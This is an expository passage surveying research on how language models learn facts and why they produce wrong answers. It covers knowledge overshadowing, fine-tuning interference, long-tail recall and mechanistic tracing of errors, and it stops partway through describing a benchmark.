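A model can also give a wrong answer because it hasn't finished learning. Nichani and colleagues studied a task in which each training sequence contains a subject such as "France", a relation such as "capital" and some irrelevant words, and the model has to output the answer. They analysed a simplified one-layer transformer with perpendicular embeddings, trained by an idealised form of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts parameters to reduce the error.

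Nichani and colleagues prove that this model eventually gets every answer right. But if there are many more subjects than relations, it first goes through a stage in which it uses the relation and ignores the subject. When asked for the capital of France, it gives the capital of a random country. They call this the hallucination stage.

In one experiment, they used 16 subjects and four relations with eight possible answers each. The loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, fell in steps:

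| Stage | Loss | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start: any answer | log 32 ≈ 3.47 | 1/32 |
| Plateau: any answer that fits the relation | log 8 ≈ 2.08 | 1/8 |
| End: the right answer | near 0 | near 1 |

The theorem requires at least 128 subjects for this number of relations and answers, so the plateau appeared under a wider range of conditions than the proof covers. It also appeared with random embeddings and the usual softmax attention.

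The relation comes first because each relation appears in training more often than each subject. With 16 subjects and four relations, a given relation is in a quarter of the sequences and a given subject is in a sixteenth.

Errors at this stage are guesses from the model's prior, as DeepSeek-V3's dates for Kalai's birthday seem to have been. Asked about France, the model is no more likely to answer with Belgium's capital than with Japan's. When a fact is weakly learned, the model can therefore give a plausible wrong answer without blending neighbouring examples.

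How long the stage lasts depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters. Li, Di and colleagues (2026) analysed the same task with S subjects and R relations in *Muon Learns Facts Better*. Under gradient descent, learning the subjects takes about √(S/R) times as long as learning the relations, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, the subjects take about twice as long. The Muon optimizer makes updates equally large in all directions of a weight matrix, which stops frequent features from dominating and brings the ratio close to 1. For an idealised version of Adam, another common optimizer, the ratio depends on the embeddings, and with some embeddings the model learns the subjects first.

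Li and colleagues then trained Pythia, a language model with 35 million parameters, on questions about 8,192 fictional people with six attributes each, or 49,152 facts. With plain gradient descent on random batches, the model made little progress in matching attributes to people until about step 10,000. It progressed much earlier with Muon, and AdamW, a variant of Adam, was in between. After step 30,000 the model's accuracy was similar with all three, so on this task Muon shortened the slow early stage but did not leave the model with more facts.

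Under all three optimizers, most errors were about the subject. When asked for one person's birthplace, the model gave another person's. It may have guessed from the prior or given a fact about someone with a similar vector, and this measure of error counts both.

### How a deeper transformer acquires facts

Zucchet and colleagues observed a similar sequence in an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters. They trained it on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of residence. They tested it on sentences that had not appeared in training for the person described, so a model that had only memorised wording would fail.

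The model quickly learned how common each attribute value was. Its performance then plateaued at the level of an ideal model that has these overall statistics but no information about individuals. It learned which attributes belonged to whom only after this plateau, whose length was nearly proportional to the number of people.

The model was still changing during the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues saved one model's attention patterns at different points in training, then trained a second model from scratch with those patterns imposed on it. With patterns from after the plateau, the second model had no plateau. They conclude that the model must build the attention circuits for recall before it can store individual facts efficiently. Including some people more often than others in the training data shortened the plateau but then slowed learning about the rarer people.

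They also tested the model on people who were not in the training data. Before the model learned facts about individuals, it assigned each attribute value a probability based on how common it was, which was the best it could do. As soon as it began to learn those facts, it also became overconfident about people it had not seen, giving them specific and wrong attributes. It was still less confident about them than about people in the training data.

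This fits the matrix model, in which the memory can give Cal Ana's home town only after storing it, and then assigns that town 75% for Cal and 96% for Ana. It also counts against the view that all such errors are guesses from overall frequencies, because a model that only guessed that way would not become overconfident. But overconfidence alone doesn't show whose attributes the model gave the strangers.

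When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before learning much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped only partly. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a small feed-forward network with no attention layers showed the same forgetting. Both findings suggest the damage was in the feed-forward memories.

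### Crowding or lack of space

New facts could damage old ones because the model is running out of space, or because the new facts overlap with particular old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, separated these possibilities in real language models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They fine-tuned each model on 8,000 facts that it already recalled reliably and 8,000 that it never got right. They then tested it on other facts that it had recalled reliably before. The results for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, were:

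| Parameters changed in fine-tuning | New facts learned | Other old facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Fine-tuning alone did little harm, as the last row shows. The damage occurred when fine-tuning introduced new facts, which the model learned almost entirely through its feed-forward layers.

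Kaplan and colleagues then taught models invented facts, varying the number of facts and the type of name. The invented entities had either realistic names, such as "Bergadena" for a city in Greece, or random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Realistic names made the model forget old facts, and the effect grew sharply with the number of new facts. After learning about Bergadena, for example, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts.

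If lack of space were the main cause, a million identifiers should have done at least as much damage as a smaller number of names. The result also counts against the idea that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts simply teaches a model to answer when it should not, because both kinds of entity would teach that. This is the best evidence so far for the crowding that the interpolation explanation predicts. But realistic names and random strings differ in ways other than overlap, such as how the model splits them into tokens. The experiment also measured the loss of facts the model used to recall, while the interpolation explanation is mainly about facts it never learned well.

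This kind of interference is not inevitable. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the model with a penalty for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The model learned nearly as many new facts as without the penalty, and its accuracy on the old facts fell by about 2 percentage points from its peak instead of 15.

### Embeddings that training arranges

The capacity results assume random embeddings and at most two layers. Giorlandino and colleagues show that the limit stays the same if all the vectors are stretched along some directions, but their result doesn't cover the clusters of similar entities that training on text produces.

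In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to memorise a network of points in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one centre. The training data contained every link between neighbouring points, but complete paths to only some of the endpoints. For the other endpoints, the model had to produce the whole path from the centre outwards.

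This would be very hard for a model that could only look up single links, because choosing the first step would require tracing the path back from the endpoint, and training doesn't reward the steps in between. Yet the models succeeded, even on very large networks. Their embeddings had come to reflect the layout of the whole network, so the similarity between two points' embeddings indicated how many links apart the points were, even if they had never appeared together in training. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this geometric memory and contrast it with associative memory, in which the embeddings are random.

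Geometric memory lets a model infer connections that nobody stated, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe its recall as approximate, unlike a lookup table's, and warn that it may lead the model to hallucinate associations. Their evidence comes from artificial networks of points, and they caution that results on this kind of reasoning in natural language have been mixed.

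## Where the wrong answers come from

If fabrications are blends of nearby facts, wrong answers should match the neighbours of the missing fact more often than they match distant facts. To test this, researchers need language models whose training text they can search or control.

### Knowledge overshadowing

OLMo-7B is a language model trained on a public text collection called Dolma. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked it for people who met two conditions, such as "outstanding female AI scientists". The answer included Fei-Fei Li, but also Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. By their count, Dolma had 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. When they asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model named Albert Einstein.

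They call this knowledge overshadowing. One part of a question, A, overshadows another part, B, if

p(answer | A and B) ≈ p(answer | A)

so that the output is nearly what it would have been without B. The result can mix parts of true statements into a false one, as if a model completed "Happy Groundhog" with "Year".

A handful of examples can't show what causes such errors, so Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on data with a known imbalance. The training statements in each group shared some text, but most led to one answer and a few to another. To calculate a model's relative hallucination rate, the researchers divided how often it gave the frequent answer to the rare question by how often it answered the frequent question correctly. If a model gets the frequent question right 90% of the time and gives the same answer to the rare question 45% of the time, its rate is 50%.

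| Relative hallucination rate | Llama-2-7B, 10:1 | Llama-2-7B, 100:1 | Mistral-7B, 10:1 | Mistral-7B, 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of an event | 45.7% | 70.5% | 36.6% | 59.4% |
| Place of an event | 51.2% | 74.4% | 49.8% | 70.5% |
| Gender of a person | 57.8% | 68.2% | 50.6% | 75.3% |
| Questions with "not" | 72.7% | 83.0% | 73.6% | 88.3% |
| Random tokens | 78.5% | 100.0% | 74.3% | 100.0% |

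All the training statements counted as true, so the errors did not come from false data. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights that usually helps a model generalise, raised the hallucination rate. It similarly raised the number of gap samples in diffusion models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model over-generalises from the frequent pattern.

### A law for the hallucination rate

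Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, measured how the relative hallucination rate R depends on three quantities:

- **P**, the relative popularity, is the number of frequent statements divided by the number of rare ones.
- **L**, the relative length, is the length of the shared text plus the distinguishing text, divided by the length of the distinguishing text.
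- **S** is the size of the model.

In "A famous singer in North Korea is", for example, "singer" is one word and there are six other words, so L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7. A model completed this prompt with "Kim Jong Un", who is a politician.

They trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, with P ranging from 2 to 100 and L from 1 to 100. When P or L was not the quantity under study, they set it to 5. The models included five sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and others with up to 13 billion. (The paper puts the training data at 19.6 million tokens in its text and 1.96 million in a table.) In each case, the hallucination rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm:

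R(P) = α log(P / P_c)
R(L) = β log(L / L_c)
R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

The fitted constants α, β and γ set the slopes, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the values where each line reaches zero. Every doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to the rate. If the rate is 30% at P = 5 and 40% at P = 10, the formula gives 50% at P = 20 and reaches 100% at P = 640, so it can't hold for every ratio. The three formulas are separate fits, and they don't show what happens when two quantities change together.

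Zhang and colleagues used the lines from the random data to predict the errors of models they fine-tuned on ordinary language. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, equivalent to predicting 54% when the true rate is 50%. The results from 2024 fit a straight line less consistently. For the place of an event, doubling the imbalance from 25:1 to 50:1 and again to 100:1 raised Llama-2-7B's rate by 8.4 and then 6.6 points, but raised GPT-J's rate by 12.2 and then 23.6 points.

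The rate rises with model size, which is surprising because larger models can store more facts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their data more efficiently, so rare statements become less distinct. In the 2024 experiments with random tokens, however, the effect within one model family was small. The average rate was 77.3% for the smallest Pythia model and 82.1% for the largest, which is more than 17 times as large.

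Popularity and length would be expected to have these effects in an associative memory that adds up its stored facts. Suppose two prompts of five tokens share four of them, and each prompt's vector is the normalised sum of perpendicular token vectors. Their similarity is then 4/5, or 0.8. If the memory stored the frequent statement five times and the rare one once, the rare prompt gives its own answer a score of 1 and the frequent answer a score of 5 × 0.8 = 4. More repetitions of the frequent statement or a longer shared part would raise the wrong answer's score further. This calculation explains the direction of the effects but not their logarithmic form.

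### Neighbour or common answer?

The experiments with random tokens are good evidence that wrong answers come from neighbours, at least if prompts that share most of their text are also close inside the model. For each ratio, the 2025 study used 100 groups of statements, each with its own shared tokens. A model that based its answers on overall frequency would rarely give the frequent answer from the right group.

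The questions about places are weaker evidence. In one group, five examples about different events had the answer "Dubai" and one had the answer "Istanbul". The six examples shared only the question "Where was this event location?" A model that answers "Dubai" for the Istanbul event is guessing the most common answer to that form of question.

The same ambiguity affects real cases. When Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, it answered "Kaplan" instead of Yi Tay. Kaplan wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws, and this looks like a neighbour's answer because the two papers share a topic and part of a title. But when Qwen named Yoshua Bengio as a very famous African machine learning researcher, it may have given the most common answer to the question without the word "African".

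### Restoring the ignored words

If a model answers as though a word were missing, one can remove that word on purpose and look for answers that depend on it. Zhang and colleagues' decoding method, CoDA, masks the words of a prompt one at a time to find the one with too little influence. It then scores each likely next token y by

log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt without the word)

Suppose Bengio has a probability of 0.30 with "African" in the prompt and 0.40 without it, while a researcher from Africa has 0.10 with it and 0.01 without it. The ratios of the first probability to the second are 0.75 and 10, so the method picks the African researcher. The method is limited to tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability, to avoid promoting absurd answers.

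| Accuracy of Llama-2-7B | Usual decoding | CoDA |
|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with a changed ending | 28.8% | 41.9% |
| Documents with a changed answer | 8.5% | 26.8% |
| Overshadowed dates | 41.4% | 65.0% |
| Overshadowed random tokens | 20.8% | 46.8% |
| Natural Questions | 22.1% | 24.3% |
| TriviaQA | 56.0% | 56.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.7% | 41.2% |

The first four tests contain conflicts that favour overshadowing. In the first two, the prompt supplies the information the model has to follow. The method made little difference on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two collections of ordinary factual questions. Either overshadowing by a single word causes few of the errors there, or the method often fails to find the word.

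An earlier version from 2024 lowered hallucination rates by a relative 11.2% to 39.4%. On questions about celebrities, it reduced Llama-2-13B's rate from 86.1% to 76.4%. Repeating the neglected condition in the prompt was less reliable and sometimes increased errors.

### Inference and fabrication from one mechanism

In overshadowing, a common fact competes with a rare one, but a model can also borrow an answer for a fact it has never seen. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, give the example of a model that learns where several people live and which language some of them speak. If it then learns only that Raul lives in Paris, it may infer that he speaks French. But if the Parisians it has learned about happen to code in Java, it may also infer that Raul does.

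The researchers fine-tuned five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on data about invented people. The data paired five first facts, such as cities, with five second facts, such as languages. It gave both facts for 20% of the people and only the first for the rest. They then measured how highly each model ranked the second fact implied by the pattern, with 0 as the top rank.

For real pairs of cities and languages, the average rank was between 0 and 0.13. For unrelated or deliberately wrong pairs, such as sports paired with music, it ranged from 0.15 to 4.55. Random guessing among the five second facts would average 2. Of the 20 results for unrelated or wrong pairs, 17 were below 2 and ten were below 1, so the models usually learned the false connection, but not always well. The worst result came from Qwen-2-7B on cities paired with the wrong languages, where its earlier training would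 have favoured the right ones.

Huang and colleagues explain the effect with a one-layer transformer. Its attention layer multiplies an output matrix by a value matrix, but a single matrix can replace the two and represent exactly the same functions. Both versions learned all the training facts, but only the version with two matrices extended the pattern to people whose second fact was missing.

The difference comes from which solution training selects. With a single matrix, gradient descent favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. Nothing in the training data requires an entry that links Raul to French, so that entry stays at zero and the model spreads its probability evenly over the languages. With two matrices, training favours a small nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which tends to be small when rows and columns follow a few common patterns.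 Treating Raul like the other people in Paris makes this norm smaller, so training favours that solution.

They prove that the predicted answer's score exceeds every other answer's score by at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

where m_train is the number of people per group with both facts in the training data, and m_test is the number with only the first. The wrong answers on the training data must trail by at least 1, which sets the scale. With one person of the first type for every four of the second, the margin is at least 0.5. It is above zero even if only one person has both facts, so a few coincidences can be enough.

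The single-matrix model guesses from the prior, while the two-matrix model borrows its answer from people who share a fact with Raul. Ordinary transformers keep the two matrices separate, which suggests that they tend to borrow too, but the proof covers only a simplified layer with fixed attention. Borrowing is also often right, so "Raul speaks French" may be true rather than a fabrication.

### Tracing an answer to its trigger

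Starting from a false answer, one can also search the prompt for the words that caused it. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, measure the association between a set of words s in the prompt and a set of words o in the output by

Ψ(o, s) = log [p(o | s) / p(o)]

The words in s don't have to be next to each other. If "Elton John" appears in 1% of all outputs but 8% of outputs when the prompt mentions *The Lion King*, for which he wrote songs, the association is log 8, or about 2.1. In one of their examples, a model answered "Elton John" to a prompt about a successful singer born in New York, and adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made that answer more likely.

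If the associations are independent, they add up:

log p(o | prompt) = log p(o) + Σ Ψ(o, s)

The sum runs over the sets of words in the prompt. A strong association with the wrong answer can outweigh the one with the right answer and produce a confident error. If no set of words is strongly associated with either answer, only log p(o) is left, which reflects how common the answer is in general. The formula therefore covers both borrowed answers and prior guesses. Sun and colleagues connect weak associations with rare facts, unfamiliar inputs and insufficient training.

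To find a trigger, their method replaces parts of the prompt with other words and records which parts keep producing the same false answer. In one test, they kept half of each prompt and filled in the rest with random or generated text. The false answer came back 46.5% of the time in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, compared with 19.8% for the best of the other methods that finished. In another case, they gave GPT-4o a web link to a 2014 preprint and asked for a summary. It instead described the famous paper that introduced the Adam optimizer, and it still did so when they replaced most of the prompt with nonsense but kept parts of the link.

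Sun and colleagues also searched about 400 million documents from Dolma for OLMo-7B's triggers and false answers. The more often a trigger's documents also contained the false answer, the more reliably the trigger produced it, with a correlation of 0.72. This links wrong answers to particular patterns in the training text, but it doesn't show that the model stored the two facts close together, because words can appear in the same document for many reasons.

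### From Elon Ganor to Elon Musk

Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, looked for the point inside the model where an answer goes wrong. A transformer keeps a running vector at each position in the text, and every layer adds to it. Their method takes this vector at the position where the answer will appear and finds the words whose output vectors match it best. It then changes the part of the prompt that most supports one of these words and measures how much the probability of another word falls. Repeating this produces a map of related words for each layer.

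One map comes from a prompt about Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur. By the last layer, words related to Elon Musk dominated, and the model gave "Elon Musk" a much higher probability than "Elon Ganor". Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to descriptions such as "founded multiple tech companies", which often accompany Musk in training text. The two men also share a first name, so changing the name in the prompt would be an easy way to test how much the descriptions contribute. This is a clear example of what the interpolation explanation predicts, but one prompt can't show how often such errors occur.

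Their larger test used ambiguous words. In a prompt where "river" showed that "bank" meant a riverbank, the words most similar to the vector were about rivers at layer 15 but about money at layers 23 and 27. For each layer, they added up the vector's similarity to the listed words and calculated what share came from words that fitted the context. The final layer's share had a correlation of −0.863 with the error rate.

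That figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model computes its next-word probabilities from the final vector, so a final vector that matches the wrong words should produce wrong answers. The gradual shift in earlier layers is more informative. The models in the main test also had about a billion parameters or fewer, and the questions were mostly about using the prompt correctly rather than recalling facts.

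### Choosing between similar people

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tested newer models on 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with very similar profiles. Each question gave a description that suited both scientists, followed by one fact that ruled one of them out. The models had to choose between the two names without searching the web. Separate questions checked whether the models could recall the relevant fact about each scientist.

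| Model and amount of reasoning | Errors with names only | Errors with both profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors where both facts were recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 0% | 78% |
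| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2% | 0% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 0% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 0% | 53% |

Gemini's error rate may be low partly because it helped write the questions. Every model made many errors even when it could state both facts if asked for them separately, so missing knowledge can't explain all the errors. Supplying the profiles removed nearly all of them, as the interpolation explanation predicts, but it also made recall unnecessary.

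The paper's explanation resembles overshadowing. It treats an answer as a competition between the path that satisfies the question and a shortcut that was more common in training. If the prompt doesn't change the odds between them, the shortcut wins. The theory only applies when the model has learned such a shortcut, so it doesn't cover questions without a strong association.

Errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a general preference for famous people doesn't explain the results. The wrong scientist was more famous in 61.3% of the questions, but in only 45–57% of the errors. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning made errors on 8.2% of these questions and 13.5% of the others. This doesn't refute the overshadowing law, which concerns the frequency of statements that share text with the question. Fame was measured by Wikipedia page views, page length and links,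 and models may have learned more about famous scientists, making them easier to rule out.

The test can't show that models prefer neighbours to distant facts, because both options are neighbours. A wrong choice is nearly always the other scientist, whatever caused the error.

### Failed lookup and failed selection

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that errors arise at two stages of recall. They gave three models tens of thousands of fill-in prompts, such as "The capital city of France is". For each wrong answer, they checked whether the right answer was among the top 1% of words in the output of any feed-forward layer at the end of the subject's name.

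If it hadn't, they attributed the error to the lookup of facts about the subject and called it an "enrichment" hallucination. If it had, they attributed the error to the later selection among those facts and called it an "extraction" hallucination.

| | Llama-2 (7B) | Pythia (6.9B) | GPT-J (6B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Errors from failed lookup | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
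| Errors from failed selection | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

To test this division, Yu and colleagues added noise to the subject's vector until the model ranked the right answer above the wrong one. They then swapped individual internal states between the original and corrected runs to see which affected the error. Early feed-forward layers mattered most for failed lookup, and late attention layers for failed selection. The exact shares are less certain because they depend on the 1% threshold and on reading intermediate layers as if they were final ones, a method they describe as only approximate.

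Wrong answers may not always come from similar people or things. When selection fails, the model may have found the right fact but given another fact about the same subject, such as a person's workplace instead of their birthplace. The workplace is still a neighbouring fact, but storing facts about similar people more accurately would not fix the error. Many such errors may involve facts that are stored but not recalled.

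In failed lookup, the subjects were often obscure and the wrong answers often made no sense, so they don't look like plausible blends. Even so, in both failed lookup and failed selection, wrong answers were closer to the subject on average than right ones. The average inner product between the subject's vector and the answer's vector was 0.81 for wrong answers and 0.47 for right ones in failed lookup, and 1.69 and 1.17 in failed selection. These comparisons don't include other possible wrong answers, so they can't show that the model chose the nearest one.

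The model's uncertainty doesn't clearly separate the groups either. Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain when lookup fails, but in their table, uncertainty is slightly higher when selection fails (4.76) than when lookup fails (4.54).

### When there is nothing to borrow

One can also think of recall as movement towards an attractor, a state that a system settles into from nearby starting points. In the associative memories with energy functions, stored patterns and false mixtures are both attractors. If recall of an unlearned fact works the same way, a question about it might end up at a neighbour's answer. But an unlearned fact may also have no attractor at all, in which case the model's internal state would not settle on any particular answer, and small differences or the most common answers would decide the output.

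This is an analogy, because a transformer passes each state through a fixed number of layers rather than running until the state settles. Still, if there is a pull towards a neighbour, rewording the question should often lead back to the same few answers. If there isn't, the answers should scatter or follow general frequencies, which would fit either failed lookup or the weak associations described by Sun and colleagues.

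Arbitrary dates and numbers seem especially likely to fall into this group, because similar people have no reason to share a birthday. DeepSeek-V3's dates for Kalai's birthday varied, and one of them, "01-01", looks like a default value. The model could still have copied a similar person's birthday, though.

### Three kinds of wrong answer

The evidence points to three kinds of wrong answer. Neighbour substitution means giving the complete answer to a similar question.

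| Kind | Where the answer comes from | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour substitution | One similar fact | "Elon Musk" for Elon Ganor |
| Splice | Parts of several true statements | GPT-4o's title for Kalai's dissertation |
| Prior guess | What is common for such questions | "01-01" for Kalai's birthday |

Whether a wrong answer is a neighbour substitution or a prior guess depends on how much of the question still affects the answer. If the model ignores only "African" in a question about African researchers, it gives the usual answer to a slightly broader question. If it ignores everything except "When was this person born?", it gives a common date. Overshadowing can therefore produce either kind of error.

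Several tests could help tell them apart:

- **Changing the name.** If an invented name leads to the same range of answers, they are probably prior guesses. If the answers change with the name, the model may be borrowing from people with similar names.
- **Asking repeatedly.** Prior guesses should follow the general frequency of answers, while borrowed answers should cluster on a few related facts. This can fail if many neighbours compete.
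- **Removing the suspected source.** Researchers could train a small model again without the neighbour's fact. If the same wrong answer returns, that fact was not necessary for it.

The last test is the strongest because it changes the supposed cause, but it is too expensive to run on the largest models. With an open model such as OLMo, researchers can at least search the training text for the parts of a suspected splice.

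The shares reported for failed lookup and failed selection come from older models. They describe where recall went wrong but not which facts the answers came from, because a failed lookup could lead to either a neighbour's answer or a prior guess. The tests on pairs of scientists cover newer models, but they offer only two names, which leaves almost no room for splices or prior guesses. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* warns against using its results to estimate how common hallucinations are in practice, and it excludes open-ended fabrication, such as invented dissertation titles.

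## What happens to facts that appear rarely

The interpolation explanation predicts more errors on facts that appear rarely in the training text and have many close neighbours. Studies since 2022 confirm that rarity leads to errors, but newer work has changed the explanation, because the strongest models seem to have stored many of the rare facts they get wrong.

### Counting documents and page views

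Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents supported each answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To find such documents, they ran 2.1 terabytes of text through software that links names to database entries. The counts are rough. In a sample of 300 matched documents, a third contained enough to answer the question they were matched to, and another 27% contained something relevant.

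Accuracy closely followed the number of relevant training documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. Human annotators who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so those questions weren't simply harder.

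To test for causation, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on web text. They then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the collection, and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It changed little on questions that had few, because the first model already did badly on them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about common facts than about rare ones.

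Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured popularity by the monthly Wikipedia page views of a question's subject, which are easier to collect. Their PopQA dataset has about 14,000 questions on 16 relations, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. Accuracy rose with popularity for almost every relation. The correlation was stronger in larger models, at about 0.4 for the largest GPT-3 model and 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

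Questions about countries were an exception, because models did well on them even when the subject was obscure. Mallen and colleagues suggest that models infer some answers from the subject's name and otherwise give the most common answer, such as "red" for a colour. When these guesses happen to be right, accuracy on rare facts can overstate how many of them a model has stored.

Kandpal and colleagues' counts also allow a rough check on crowding. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy did not correlate with how often either name appeared on its own. Crowding should cause more errors about frequently mentioned subjects, because they have many other facts that could interfere. But models may also represent those subjects better, and the two effects could cancel out.

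### How far scale was expected to help

In 2022, larger models seemed unlikely to solve the problem of recalling rare facts. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, accuracy was 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 16% for one with 20 billion and 19% for the largest GPT-3 model. Mallen and colleagues expected larger models to remember somewhat less popular facts, but not to reach far into the long tail. They proposed looking up information only for questions about less popular subjects.

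Kandpal and colleagues found that BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extending that trend, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM, to match humans or a strong specialised system, though they give the figure as 10¹⁵ in their introduction. They didn't expect more varied text to help much either, because the five training collections they compared covered largely the same facts.

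These forecasts were too pessimistic. In *ShadowBench* (2026), frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered more than 98% of direct questions about popular entities, and accuracy on niche entertainment entities reached 78%. The questions differ from PopQA's, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but nobody has trained a model with anywhere near 10¹⁸ parameters. The 2022 trend line was based on one family of models trained on the same text, so it couldn't account for better data or training methods.

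Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and checked the title, authors, year and other details against databases. For 16 models of known size, the quality of the references, on a scale from 0 to 1, followed

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula explained 60% of the variation. In a straight-line approximation, ten times as many works on a topic raised quality by about 0.08. Ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the four model families.

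Smith and colleagues explain this with the same kind of interference as in the matrix memory. The signal for a fact grows with its frequency, while the noise from other facts shrinks as the model gains dimensions. This noise comes from the whole memory rather than from close neighbours. Their results are some evidence against crowding, because models did better on topics with more papers, even though those topics also have more similar titles to confuse. However, S combines how often a model sees each fact with how many facts there are, so it can't show the effect of crowding when frequency is equal.

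### Training on a known set of facts

When a commercial model gets a rare fact wrong, outsiders usually can't tell whether it ever saw the fact. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, avoided this problem by training models from scratch on facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. Each fact consisted of a subject, a relation and an object, for example an album, the relation "track" and a song title. Each fact appeared once in each pass through the data. The researchers gave a model the subject and relation, and counted its answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects listed for that pair.

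The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters. On a dataset of about 6.5 million facts, the largest model hallucinated on about 5% of the facts it had seen, even after the longest training. When it always chose the most likely next token, the rate fell to about 1.5%. On unseen facts, every model hallucinated at least 50% of the time.

Models needed 20 or more passes through the data to get close to the lowest rate for their size, while developers usually train language models for one or a few. The models also had to be about ten times larger than the usual guideline recommends for that amount of data. With long training, errors on unseen facts eventually rose. This resembles Zucchet and colleagues' finding that their model became overconfident about people absent from its training data as it learned facts about individuals.

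The best models still answered about half of the unseen questions correctly. Hron and colleagues had divided the data by subject, so the models had not been trained on any facts listed under the subjects in these questions. The right answers must have come from the subject's name, from answers that are common for the relation, or from mentions of the subject in facts listed under other subjects.

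With model size and the number of passes over the data fixed, models trained on a dataset ten times as large hallucinated more often about facts they had seen. More text usually helps because ordinary text repeats facts and patterns. Here, every added item was a new fact, and the models couldn't infer many of these facts from others. Limited memory would explain the result, but so would crowding, because a larger dataset also gives each fact more neighbours.

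A lower hallucination rate isn't always an improvement, because a model can hallucinate less simply by making fewer claims, as Hron and colleagues point out. Many questions in the data had several right answers, such as the names of everyone who wrote a paper, and a model that always chose the most likely token gave fewer of the right answers.

Hron and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect the remaining errors, and these had a lower area under the precision-recall curve on larger models. Some of this drop comes from the measure itself, because a classifier that guesses at random gets an area equal to the share of hallucinations, which is lower for larger models. They did not adjust for this.

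### Separating encoding from recall

A model that gets a fact wrong may still have stored it. Calderon and colleagues designed the WikiProfile benchmark to separate encoding (whether a fact is in the weights) from recall (whether the model can produce it when asked). They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each fact, and collected eight answers to every question.

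One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test whether a model had encoded this fact, the researchers gave it the beginning of the band's Wikipedia article, stopping just before Paterson's name, and had it continue the sentence. In a second test, they gave it nearly the same text followed by a question about the bassist.

To test recall, they took the article away. They asked for the bassist who formed the band with three former members of Friends Again, and then, in reverse, for the band that Paterson formed with them. Each question came in two wordings. The grade for a question q is the share of clearly right or wrong answers that are right:

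g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

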